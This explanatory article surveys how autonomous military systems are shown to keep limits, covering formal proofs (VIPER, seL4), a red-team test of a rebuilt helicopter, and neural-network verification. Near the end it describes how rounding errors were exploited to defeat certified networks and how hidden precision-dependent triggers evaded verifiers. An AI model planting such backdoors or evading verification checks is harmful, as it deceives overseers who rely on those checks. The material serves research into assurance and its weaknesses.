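# Proving that autonomous military systems stay within limits: the methods, the dispute over proof, and dual use

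## What it means to show that an autonomous system will stay within limits

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as an armed drone, an undersea vehicle or a ship's missile-defence gun, that does some of its work without a person approving each step. Armed forces set limits on these machines, such as places they must not enter, weapons they must not release without permission and people they must not attack. Showing that a machine will keep to such limits means giving somebody good grounds to believe it before the machine goes out, often to a place where no operator can reach it by radio. Specialists in software verification, aviation safety, weapons law and arms control all contribute to the subject, and they have quite different ideas of what good grounds are.

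The United States is quickly expanding its use of autonomous military systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply them across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In a June memo, the president had already told the military to adopt AI faster and to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave early September as the deadline for that update.

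### Autonomy and autonomous weapons

Autonomy can be defined simply as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, using a program that interacts with the machine's surroundings. This is roughly the definition in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which catalogued 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The report divides the process into sensing, deciding and acting. The program can be very simple. One of the report's examples is a landmine, which follows a single rule to detonate if the weight on it falls between two set values.

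Specialists use "autonomous" in at least three ways. Some use it to describe how closely a person is involved. A person "in the loop" gives input at some stage of the task, one "on the loop" watches and can step in, and one "out of the loop" leaves the machine to run entirely on its own. Others classify machines as automatic, automated or autonomous by how well they cope with uncertainty, though in practice they struggle to say which label fits a given machine. Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer to ask which functions a machine performs alone, since many people worry about autonomous targeting but few about autonomous navigation. This third usage suits the question of limits best, because a limit applies to a particular function, such as where the machine flies or what it fires at.

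The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" still matter in policy. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible because the official was describing the present, but a human who monitors the future systems in the doctrine would be on the loop, not in it.

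An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets (uses force against them) without further human intervention. The 2023 US directive defines it in nearly the same words. The directive distinguishes it from a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Red Cross uses a close variant of the US definition. In June 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks on these weapons proposed a version that adds a third verb, "identify, select, and engage". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) presents this version alongside the other two.

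Few people are satisfied with these definitions. One complaint is that they are too broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual wording covers ordinary equipment that armed forces have owned for decades. The Phalanx gun, which searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input, entered service in 1980. The British defence ministry used a narrower definition in 2017, reserving the term for systems that understand "higher-level intent", a test that Phalanx would surely fail.

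The other complaint is that the definitions are vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some additions to the American directive but called several of its changes to definitions and terms problematic. Sari finds no agreed account of what selecting a target involves. If an operator tells a drone to look for a certain type of vehicle and the drone finds one, it is unsettled whether "selection" covers both the operator's choice of type and the drone's finding of the vehicle, or only the drone's step. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks updating the American wording would be enough.

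The dispute affects proof in two ways. First, the definition determines which systems must go through the stricter review. Second, the label "semi-autonomous" depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do, so someone still has to show that it will actually engage only the targets the operator selected.

### One drone, two buyers

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Drones, chips and AI models can all be dual use, and so can much of the technology behind autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that civilian industry led the field and that arms makers spent far less on research, although armed forces could rarely adopt commercial technology without modifying it.

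Take a small drone that can hover, cruises at 20 m/s and flies a planned route by itself. Its maker sells the one design to two customers. A survey company uses it to photograph roofs and power lines. An army fits it with a munition and sends it to look for enemy vehicles, and sometimes to strike them. A hospital stands in the area where each of them flies, and both customers want the same promise from the maker: the drone will stay out of a zone of radius 300 m around the hospital. (The drone is imaginary and so are its numbers.)

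The statement "It will stay out" leaves open exactly what the maker is claiming, under which assumptions, and to whom the maker must show it.

The promise is a constraint: a statement of what a system must never do, or must always do, under stated conditions. Before anyone can check it they need a specification, which is the constraint written precisely enough for a machine or a tester to work with. Let $p(t)$ be the drone's horizontal position at time $t$ and $h$ the centre of the hospital. One specification is

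$$\|p(t) - h\| \ge 300\ \text{m} \quad \text{at every } t \text{ from take-off to landing.}$$

Even this short specification settles questions that the promise left open. It doesn't include altitude, so a pass two kilometres overhead counts as a violation. It doesn't cover the munition either, so the army could release one from 310 m away, have it land on a ward, and still satisfy the specification. The maker might also offer a weaker claim, such as "the route planner never issues a waypoint inside the zone". That is much easier to establish, but it can remain true even when a gust carries the drone into the zone.

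The claim also depends on assumptions about the operating envelope, the range of conditions (speed, weather, sensors, opponents) it covers. Suppose the drone can brake at 4 m/s², its motors take half a second to respond to a stop command, and its position fix may be off by 5 m. From 20 m/s, braking takes $20^2/(2 \times 4) = 50$ m. The delay adds 10 m and the position error 5 m, so a drone heading straight for the hospital has to begin stopping 65 m outside the zone. If a 10 m/s tailwind raises its ground speed to 30 m/s, the same braking requires $112.5 + 15 + 5 = 132.5$ m. A drone set to react at 65 m could then end up 67.5 m inside the zone without any component having failed, because its operator flew it outside the envelope.

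A guarantee also assumes that every part it depends on works, and these parts are together called the trusted base. For the drone, they are the satellite receiver, the map with the hospital marked on it, the motors, the compiler that translated the source code into machine code, and any monitor that checks the rest. If a jammer feeds the receiver false positions, the drone can fly through the middle of the zone while its log shows no violation.

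The audience for the evidence also differs. The survey company may have to satisfy an insurer and an aviation regulator, who can ask for the design documents and visit the factory. The army's audience is an approving official and its own commanders, and it may keep the details secret from everyone else. An enemy government that wants to know whether the hospital is really off limits can't inspect anything, and the army will want to prevent it from doing so. Evidence that satisfies the regulator may be of no use to the enemy government because it never sees that evidence.

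### Physical, procedural and judgemental constraints

The hospital zone is a physical constraint. Physical constraints concern quantities that instruments can measure, such as area, speed and time, and are the easiest to state.

"No release without authorisation" is a procedural rule about permissions and the order of events, and a computer can check it against a record of who approved what and when. Somebody still has to specify whether an approval covers one vehicle or every vehicle in a valley, when it lapses, and what happens if a commander withdraws it while the radio link is down. But people can agree on answers to these questions and write them down.

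"Do not attack civilians", a basic rule of the laws of war, requires judgement to apply, because no sensor can measure whether a person is a civilian. An observer has to weigh the person's conduct, clothing and location, along with any available intelligence, and two careful observers can disagree about a person they see on the same screen.

The difference matters in practice at the execution boundary, the point at which a proposed action is allowed or blocked before it takes effect. In the drone, this might be a small program between the route planner and the autopilot, with another in front of the release mechanism. To enforce the hospital zone, the program checks whether the drone's predicted position falls inside a circle. To enforce authorisation, it checks for a valid, unexpired approval. To enforce the rule about civilians, it would have to make the judgement itself, which would make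 it about as hard to trust as the targeting software it was meant to restrain.

Engineers often avoid this problem by replacing a constraint that requires judgement with a physical one. The 300 m circle is one such substitute, and its purpose is to protect patients. A machine can check the circle, but a field hospital that opened yesterday and isn't on any map gets no protection from it.

### Requirements about what must never happen

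Procurement documents mostly list what a system must do, such as classify contacts with a given accuracy or navigate to a given precision. Fasano and Silva (2026) call these positive requirements in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis published in June. They argue that AI-based autonomy also needs negative requirements, which state what a system must never do, and that American defence procurement has no structured method for writing, managing or testing them.

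Fasano is a US Navy commander and Silva a civilian engineer on submarine programmes, and their thesis is about unmanned undersea vehicles. At depth these vehicles have no satellite link, and acoustic signals carry little data and drop out. Since a crew cannot count on calling the vehicle back, its limits have to be built into it. The thesis's examples include bans on attacking certain types of target, on certain manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, and on entering certain regions without authorisation, as well as conditions under which the vehicle must abort its mission and return to a safe state.

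The maker of the survey drone can show that it takes sharp enough photographs by flying it over some roofs and measuring the pictures. Showing that it never enters the hospital zone is a negative requirement and calls for a different sort of evidence. Fasano and Silva describe this as a change in the philosophy of testing, in which engineers must demonstrate that certain behaviours do not occur across a range of conditions, using many scenarios, stress tests and fault injection (deliberately breaking a part, or feeding it bad data, to see what the system does).

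The number of conditions to test grows quickly. Eight headings, ten wind speeds, five payloads, four qualities of satellite signal and three states of the radio link make 4,800 combinations, and none of them includes a wind that shifts halfway through the approach. One bad flight is enough to disprove the claim that the system never exceeds its limits. Proving the claim from good flights, however many there are, also requires an argument that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

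A negative requirement is also trivial to meet on its own. A drone that never flies, for example, never enters a hospital zone. The maker therefore has to show that the same version of the system both obeys the prohibition and does its job. These goals conflict, because a wider margin around the hospital means more roofs that the survey company cannot photograph.

In return, negative requirements offer stability. Developers retrain AI software repeatedly, and any retraining may change its behaviour unintentionally. Fasano and Silva want each new version to be checked against the same list of prohibitions before it goes to sea. To enforce the list during a mission, they propose a "sidecar", a separate software package that runs beside the mission software and blocks forbidden actions. Ideally a different contractor would build it, so that the people rewarded for mission performance are not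 also responsible for enforcing the limits.

The thesis reports no trials of this design and calls for case studies to validate the framework. It also leaves two problems unresolved. "Under any conditions" is a stronger claim than any evidence could support, as the drone in the tailwind shows, so a usable negative requirement still needs an operating envelope. The sidecar is also supposed to hold rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as executable logic alongside the safety limits, but constraints that require judgement are no easier to write when they are packaged with physical ones.

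### What different people accept as proof

Suppose the drone's maker claims to have shown that the drone will stay out. Computer scientists who work on formal verification would want a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies its specification in every case the model covers. Control engineers and aviation-safety engineers tend to trust runtime assurance, in which a simple, independent monitor watches the complicated software and overrides it before it breaks a limit. Defence ministries rely mostly on a record of tests that an accountable official judges. This record is sometimes arranged as an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Arms-control specialists look for evidence that a rival state could check without taking the owner's word for it. One candidate is attestation, in which hardware produces a cryptographically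 signed statement of which software it is running.

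## Mathematical proof of software

Specialists in formal verification hold the strictest standard. Their first argument is that testing leaves too many cases unchecked. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers can receive $2^{64}$ different pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Programs are usually harder to test exhaustively, because what they do next can depend on everything that has happened since start-up. Computer scientists such as Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted to put programming on a mathematical footing, thought the only sure way to show that a program would never do something was a deduction that covers every case at once.

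Undetected bugs can be tiny. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American troops. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports that the suspected cause was an error of 0.0001 per cent in how the radar software represented time. By then governments had started to ask for proof. From 1983 the US Department of Defense reserved its highest computer-security rating for systems with a mathematical proof that the design met a formal model of security. In 1986 British government advisers wanted proof wherever a computer failure could kill more than ten people.

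### A small proof about the example drone

Suppose the drone's maker has put a zone check between the route planner and the motors, and wants to prove only that no command reaches the motors without passing the check.

The maker first needs a model, a mathematical description of the software that leaves out everything irrelevant. This one has four parts. A buffer $b$ holds the latest command from the planner, and a flag $f$ is true when that command is cleared to go. $P$ is the set of commands that the check has passed so far, and $S$ is the set of commands that the software has sent to the motors. Every command carries its own serial number, so an old approval can't cover a new command. At the start $P$ and $S$ are empty and $f$ is false. After that the software can make three moves, in any order and any number of times:

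- *Propose*: the planner writes a new command into $b$, and the software sets $f$ to false.
- *Check*: if the command in $b$ passes the zone check, the software adds it to $P$ and sets $f$ to true. Otherwise nothing changes.
- *Send*: if $f$ is true, the software sends $b$ to the motors, adds it to $S$ and sets $f$ to false.

The specification is $S \subseteq P$: everything sent is among the things passed. The natural way to prove it is by induction, which means showing that it holds at the start and that no move can break it. But $S \subseteq P$ is too weak to carry the induction alone. It doesn't rule out a state in which $f$ is true although $b$ never passed the check, and *Send* would break the rule from there. So the maker proves something stronger, called an invariant:

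$$S \subseteq P \quad \text{and} \quad (f = \text{true} \Rightarrow b \in P).$$

The invariant holds at the start, since $S$ is empty and $f$ is false. *Propose* leaves $S$ and $P$ unchanged and makes $f$ false, so the second half holds trivially. *Check* sets $f$ to true only when it also adds $b$ to $P$. *Send* adds $b$ to $S$ only when $f$ is true. The second half then guarantees that $b$ is in $P$, so the first half still holds. The invariant therefore holds after any number of moves.

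The argument assumes nothing about the planner. It could be a neural network that nobody understands, or it could be under an attacker's control, and the property would still hold. (Proofs about learned components themselves need other methods.)

If the programmer forgets to reset the flag in *Propose*, the planner can replace an approved command between *Check* and *Send*, and the new command goes out unchecked. If the planner writes ten commands a second at irregular moments and the gap lasts a microsecond, this happens about once in three hours. If the check would have refused only one command in a thousand, a forbidden command gets through about once in 2,800 flying hours. A test campaign could easily miss that, but the proof fails immediately, because after *Propose* the flag may be true while $b$ holds a command outside $P$.

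For real software the derivation is far too long to check by eye, so specialists use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a line only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The result is reliable only if the tool is sound, meaning that anything it reports as proved is true of what it analysed.

Even a sound tool proves only the properties that the maker specifies. The property here concerns the order of events, so a drone can satisfy it and still be blown over the hospital by a strong tailwind. The proof also relies on a model in which each move finishes before the next begins and no other program can alter the flag or drive the motors directly.

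### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

In the 1980s Britain's defence ministry tried to get this kind of assurance for an entire microprocessor. Three engineers at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, designed a 32-bit chip called VIPER for systems in which a computer fault could kill people. They kept the design simple and made the chip halt whenever it detected an error. VIPER was dual-use from the beginning. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* mentions work on using it to control the release of weapons from tactical aircraft, and an Australian firm built it into a railway signalling system.

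The team described VIPER at four levels. The top-level specification gave the effect of each instruction on the chip's registers and memory. The "major-state machine" divided an instruction into steps. The "block model" showed the main components and what each computed. The gate-level design was detailed enough to drive chip-making equipment. Proving that each lower level correctly implemented the one above it would show that the gate-level design correctly implemented the top-level specification.

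Cullyer proved the top link by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn, a Cambridge computer scientist whose group the ministry's laboratory had hired, then redid it in the proof assistant HOL, which took six months and more than a million inference steps. Her work invalidated the hand proof. Brock and Hunt (1991) explain in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* that the major-state description had the chip check the previous instruction, instead of the one it had just fetched, when testing for illegal instructions. The real chips did not have this error, but Cohn was not entirely reassured, since this suggested that the manufacturers were working from different design documents than the verifiers. Her completed proof did not establish that VIPER's arithmetic was correct, because both levels used the same unexamined expression for the arithmetic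 unit.

The block model did include the arithmetic. Cohn had to assemble a formal version of it from functions, diagrams and annotations, and she once swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible results from the wrong design before she noticed. She worked out what the block model does for every type of instruction, in a partial proof that MacKenzie puts at more than seven million steps. She did not prove that these results match the top-level specification, because her resources were limited and nobody had developed the theory of bit strings that the remaining steps required. Her results also depend on the assumptions that no one resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the memory always responds in time. The top-level specification left out both possibilities, so no proof against it could have shown that VIPER's time-out feature, one of its main protections, worked.

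To check the link down to the gates, Pygott used a method called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a simulation with that other input marked "unknown" covers two cases in one run. The team simulated more than 6,000 such patterns and found errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But Brock and Hunt, who reviewed the project for NASA, called the claims of formal verification "unfounded". They found no proof that the patterns covered every case. The team had analysed the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight 4-bit slices, and translated the block model between two languages by hand.

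Meanwhile the chip was on the market, advertised with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification, and newspapers made stronger claims. Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a chip itself, and that another advertised claim, of a proof reaching the gate-level design, could be called false. She warned that such claims "could have catastrophic results" if taken as a guarantee against design failure. One of the brochures she cited came from Charter Technologies, a small English firm licensed to sell VIPER software tools.

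Charter later said that it hadn't seen her 1988 report until mid-1989, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) circulated as *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. By then the Australian firm was also threatening to sue. The ministry replied that it was a matter of "interpretation of the words". But Cullyer, who had moved to a university, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of the draft NASA review.

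In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court for negligent misrepresentation of the chip's capabilities and its market. The ministry denied the allegations and had the firm post £75,000 as security for the ministry's legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, according to a report from The Independent reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). Charter's managing director blamed the collapse on losses from VIPER and on the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. Because the case was dropped, no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) presented the affair as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof".

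The dispute was over whether the checking amounted to proof. Nobody had found a bug in the chips. Cohn and the NASA reviewers used "proof" to mean a complete chain of inferences in an explicit logic. Martyn Thomas, head of a British software house, answered that most of mathematics would fail that test, and that the informal standards of working mathematicians were good enough for him. The ministry itself sided with Cohn and the reviewers. In April 1991, with the lawsuit still open, it issued a standard for safety-critical software that separated "formal proof" from "rigorous argument", the sort of reasoning that passes peer review in a scientific paper. The ministry described rigorous argument as no substitute for formal proof, and by the standard's definition nobody had proved VIPER down to its gates.

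The stricter definition seems right for a claim that something will never happen, because the hand proof of the top link was wrong even though it was a rigorous argument by a capable engineer.

### Are proofs social, and are they about machines?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, finding mistakes along the way. Program verifications, they said, never get this treatment. They are long and dull, and colleagues don't share them, so a reader has to believe them blindly or not at all.

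The people who replied to the paper disagreed with one another. One defender of verification said that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a popular vote can't decide which. Dijkstra called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", but he conceded that long formal proofs are unconvincing and wanted short ones that a person could understand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, pointed out that a human checking a long calculation is more likely to make a mistake than a machine.

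More recent answers accept that trust has to go somewhere and try to shrink what it rests on. Mathematicians already rely on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, writes Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, so they might as well rely on some software. According to the thesis *Coinductive Program Verification*, nobody needs to read a proof at all if the checker accepts it, the rules are sound and the hardware ran the check correctly. The checker can be a small program, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tools that find proofs automatically are larger, and some now produce evidence about their own work. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) describes a method that generates, on each run, a separate proof that the tool translated the program faithfully. A different program can then check it. (The tool in question is also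 called Viper but has nothing to do with the chip.)

This largely answers the 1979 objection about the inference steps, but it helps less with the specification, which people still have to read. Cohn found mistakes in VIPER's top-level specification and in the level below, and a proof checker would have accepted a valid proof that the chip met a faulty specification. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* thought the 1979 paper still rang true because real specifications and code keep changing, while proofs take a long time to produce.

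James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that program verification rests on a category mistake. People can reason about a program on paper as they do about triangles, because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, subject to the machine's imperfections. No deduction can guarantee what a physical thing will do.

Defenders mostly concede this. Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, cited Fetzer in his foreword to the NASA review and agreed that no one can claim a strict proof about a physical device. To guard against physical faults, his team had two manufacturers build VIPER by different processes, and a later version ran in pairs that halted if their results diverged. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* adds that the goal was only to raise assurance step by step, never to reach perfection. That is a fair reply, and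 it fits how engineers use calculations about bridges, but it gives up the claim that a proof alone shows what the drone over the hospital will do. The proof shows only that the drone will satisfy the specification if the hardware, the sensors and the rest of the trusted base behave as the model assumes.

### seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter

The proof about the zone check assumed that no other program could alter the flag or reach the motors. On an ordinary computer this is doubtful, because an attacker who takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change anything in memory. Researchers in Australia built seL4, a small kernel, to make such assumptions safe. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof connects the specification to the code within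 a single logic, a connection the NASA reviewers had found missing in VIPER.

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and its proof ran to some 200,000 lines. The proof took around 20 person-years, of which 11 went on seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

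The team also listed what it assumed to be correct without proof: the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Cohn had asked for this kind of statement. In 2013 other work removed the compiler from the list for one type of processor by checking that the machine code behaved as the C code did.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The engineers used seL4 to keep the parts of its software separate, so that a fault or an intruder in a non-critical part, such as the camera software, could not reach the parts that flew the aircraft. They did not try to prove all of the software correct.

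Before the rebuild, attackers could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily. In 2015 DARPA gave a red team, specialists who play the attacker, six weeks to try to take over the rebuilt aircraft. The team started inside one part of its computer system and had more access than a real enemy could expect. Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) in Quanta Magazine reports that the team failed to break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

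This is impressive, and it partly answers Fetzer, since the attackers were working on a real machine. But it was still a test, and another team, or the same team given six months, might have found a way through the hardware or some unverified component. The barriers also dealt only with intrusion. On the example drone, they would keep hijacked camera software away from the zone check, but they wouldn't ensure that the zone was in the right place or that the planner chose sensible routes.

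Whether engineers can prove properties of an autonomous system's own decisions depends heavily on how they build it. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends writing high-level decisions as explicit logical rules, which tools can check exhaustively, and confining machine learning to jobs such as recognising objects. This is reasonable for a new design, but it doesn't help a military that has already bought a system whose decisions come from a neural network.

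### After HACMS

Later programmes are trying to reduce the work that a proof like seL4's requires. DARPA's PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is meant to make proof tools quicker and easier to use. *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024), a press release in Joint Forces, announced a contract for the arms maker BAE Systems and described current tools as slow and hard to learn. It set out aims but gave no results, so it does not yet show that proofs take less work.

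Processor verification offers better evidence. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge and the chip company lowRISC have verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a 32-bit processor with built-in memory protection. According to Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox*, the proof shows that the design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions. This is close to the claim made in VIPER's brochures, but more carefully worded. The work began as a third-year undergraduate's project, according to an account from the University of Oxford.

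There has been no comparable progress with autonomous machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a June workshop report by specialists in the field, says that the problem of assuring them "remains unresolved". In one of its case studies, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm for grasping space debris, checked them with a mixture of proof and software monitors, and then tried the arm on a physical test rig. The hardware could not meet some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

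## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Autonomous systems make many of their decisions with neural networks, and the usual kind of program proof is of little use for these. A network's code only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and the methods behind seL4 could in principle prove that it does this correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well on examples. The programmer of the drone's zone check knew what the flag was for and could express that purpose as an invariant. Nobody chose the network's weights for a reason, so a programmer has no similar purpose to express. Engineers often can't write a specification either; for example, they can't define which arrays of pixels show a truck.

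Specialists therefore prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs. If $f$ is the network, $D$ a region of possible inputs and $S$ a set of acceptable outputs, the statement is

$$\text{for every } x \in D: \quad f(x) \in S.$$

The best-known version is local robustness. Here $D$ contains every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, and $S$ contains every output that assigns the original image's label.

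### Two units by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and returns $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

Suppose the example drone has a tiny network that decides how far to tilt back in order to slow down. Its input $e$ is the drone's speed above the planned speed, in m/s, and its output $y$ is the tilt in degrees:

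$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(e + 2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(e - 2), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 3h_2.$$

The maker wants to prove that $y \le 15$ for every $e$ between $-4$ and $4$.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Since $e + 2$ lies between $-2$ and $6$, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 6. Since $e - 2$ lies between $-6$ and $2$, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at most $3 \times 6 - 3 \times 0 = 18$. This bound is correct, but it is above 15, so it doesn't show whether the output stays within the limit. It is loose because it combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, but $h_1$ reaches 6 only at $e = 4$, where $h_2$ is 2.

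Splitting into cases fixes this. Each ReLU is either on (passing its sum through) or off (returning zero), which gives four cases:

- Both are off when $e \le -2$, and $y = 0$.
- Only $h_1$ is on when $-2 \le e \le 2$, and $y = 3e + 6$, which is at most 12.
- Both are on when $e \ge 2$, and $y = 3(e + 2) - 3(e - 2) = 12$.
- Only $h_2$ is on when $e$ is both below $-2$ and above 2, which is impossible.

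The tilt never exceeds 12 degrees, so the property holds. In each case the network is a linear formula, but $n$ units can produce $2^n$ cases.

The maker could also split the input range. On the pieces from $-4$ to 0, 0 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, the interval method gives upper bounds of 6, 12, 15 and 15, which are just low enough for the proof. Current tools combine these ideas in a method called branch and bound, which computes a quick bound first and splits the range only where that bound is too loose.

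### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

The landmark result involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It took five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

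Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that left gaps between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool of the same name for checking whole regions. Splitting on all 300 units, which means treating each unit's active and inactive states as separate cases, would give about $10^{90}$ cases. The paper also shows that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. The tool extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent for a while as it searches for a violation of the property, then repairs the inconsistency, and it splits on a unit only after five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

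The researchers checked ten properties. One required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was directly ahead and certain other conditions held. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property covered, in just under eight hours total. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on four more. It disproved a third after 11 hours by finding an input for which a network advised a turn that the property ruled out. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

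These proofs were an advance on testing because they ruled out bad advice at every point of a continuous region. But they covered only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

### What the tools can handle now

Tools have improved a great deal since then. The original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and the field's annual competition now allows 116 seconds for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 3,373 problems in its main track, using networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

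These totals make the field look somewhat more advanced than it is. Participants vote on which problems go into the main track. Only 18 of those problems use the network with 138 million parameters, and some of the 18 alter just a single pixel. The regions are often tiny. In one set of problems, based on a robot's camera indoors, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of their small test images correctly.

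One new set of problems uses six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. On 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, one classifier was right 84 per cent of the time. For 66 per cent of the pictures, the tool could prove that the classifier would still give the right label after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel. A second classifier, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was right only 58 per cent of the time, and the proved share fell to 35 per cent. A buyer who wants guarantees against larger changes may therefore have to accept a network that makes more mistakes.

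The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They usually don't know the right answer in advance and catch a false claim of proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. An AI coding agent wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and none of its answers were on the list of errors. Such a tool would be easier to trust if it also produced proofs that a small independent checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

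### The network on paper and the network on the chip

The hand calculation above used exact numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every step, and this rounding can invalidate a proof in two places.

The first is inside the verifier. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the rounding errors. They took a trained network that a verifier had certified as robust and searched efficiently for inputs that disproved the verifier's result.

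Rounding also changes what the deployed network computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves properties of the network with exact arithmetic, not of the deployed network, which rounds. For example, the exact value of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1. Working from left to right, a processor using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it cannot store the extra 1 beside so large a number, while one using 64-bit numbers gets 1. If the subtraction is done first, both get 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the network handles at once.

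Szász and colleagues used such sums to hide a trigger in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network read 98 per cent of the digits correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1 per cent with 32-bit arithmetic. Another version failed on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time but worked when it received ten. All eight verifiers they tested caught that version, but none caught the trigger based on precision or a harder one based on the order of addition. The harder trigger, however, did not activate in any environment the researchers tried.

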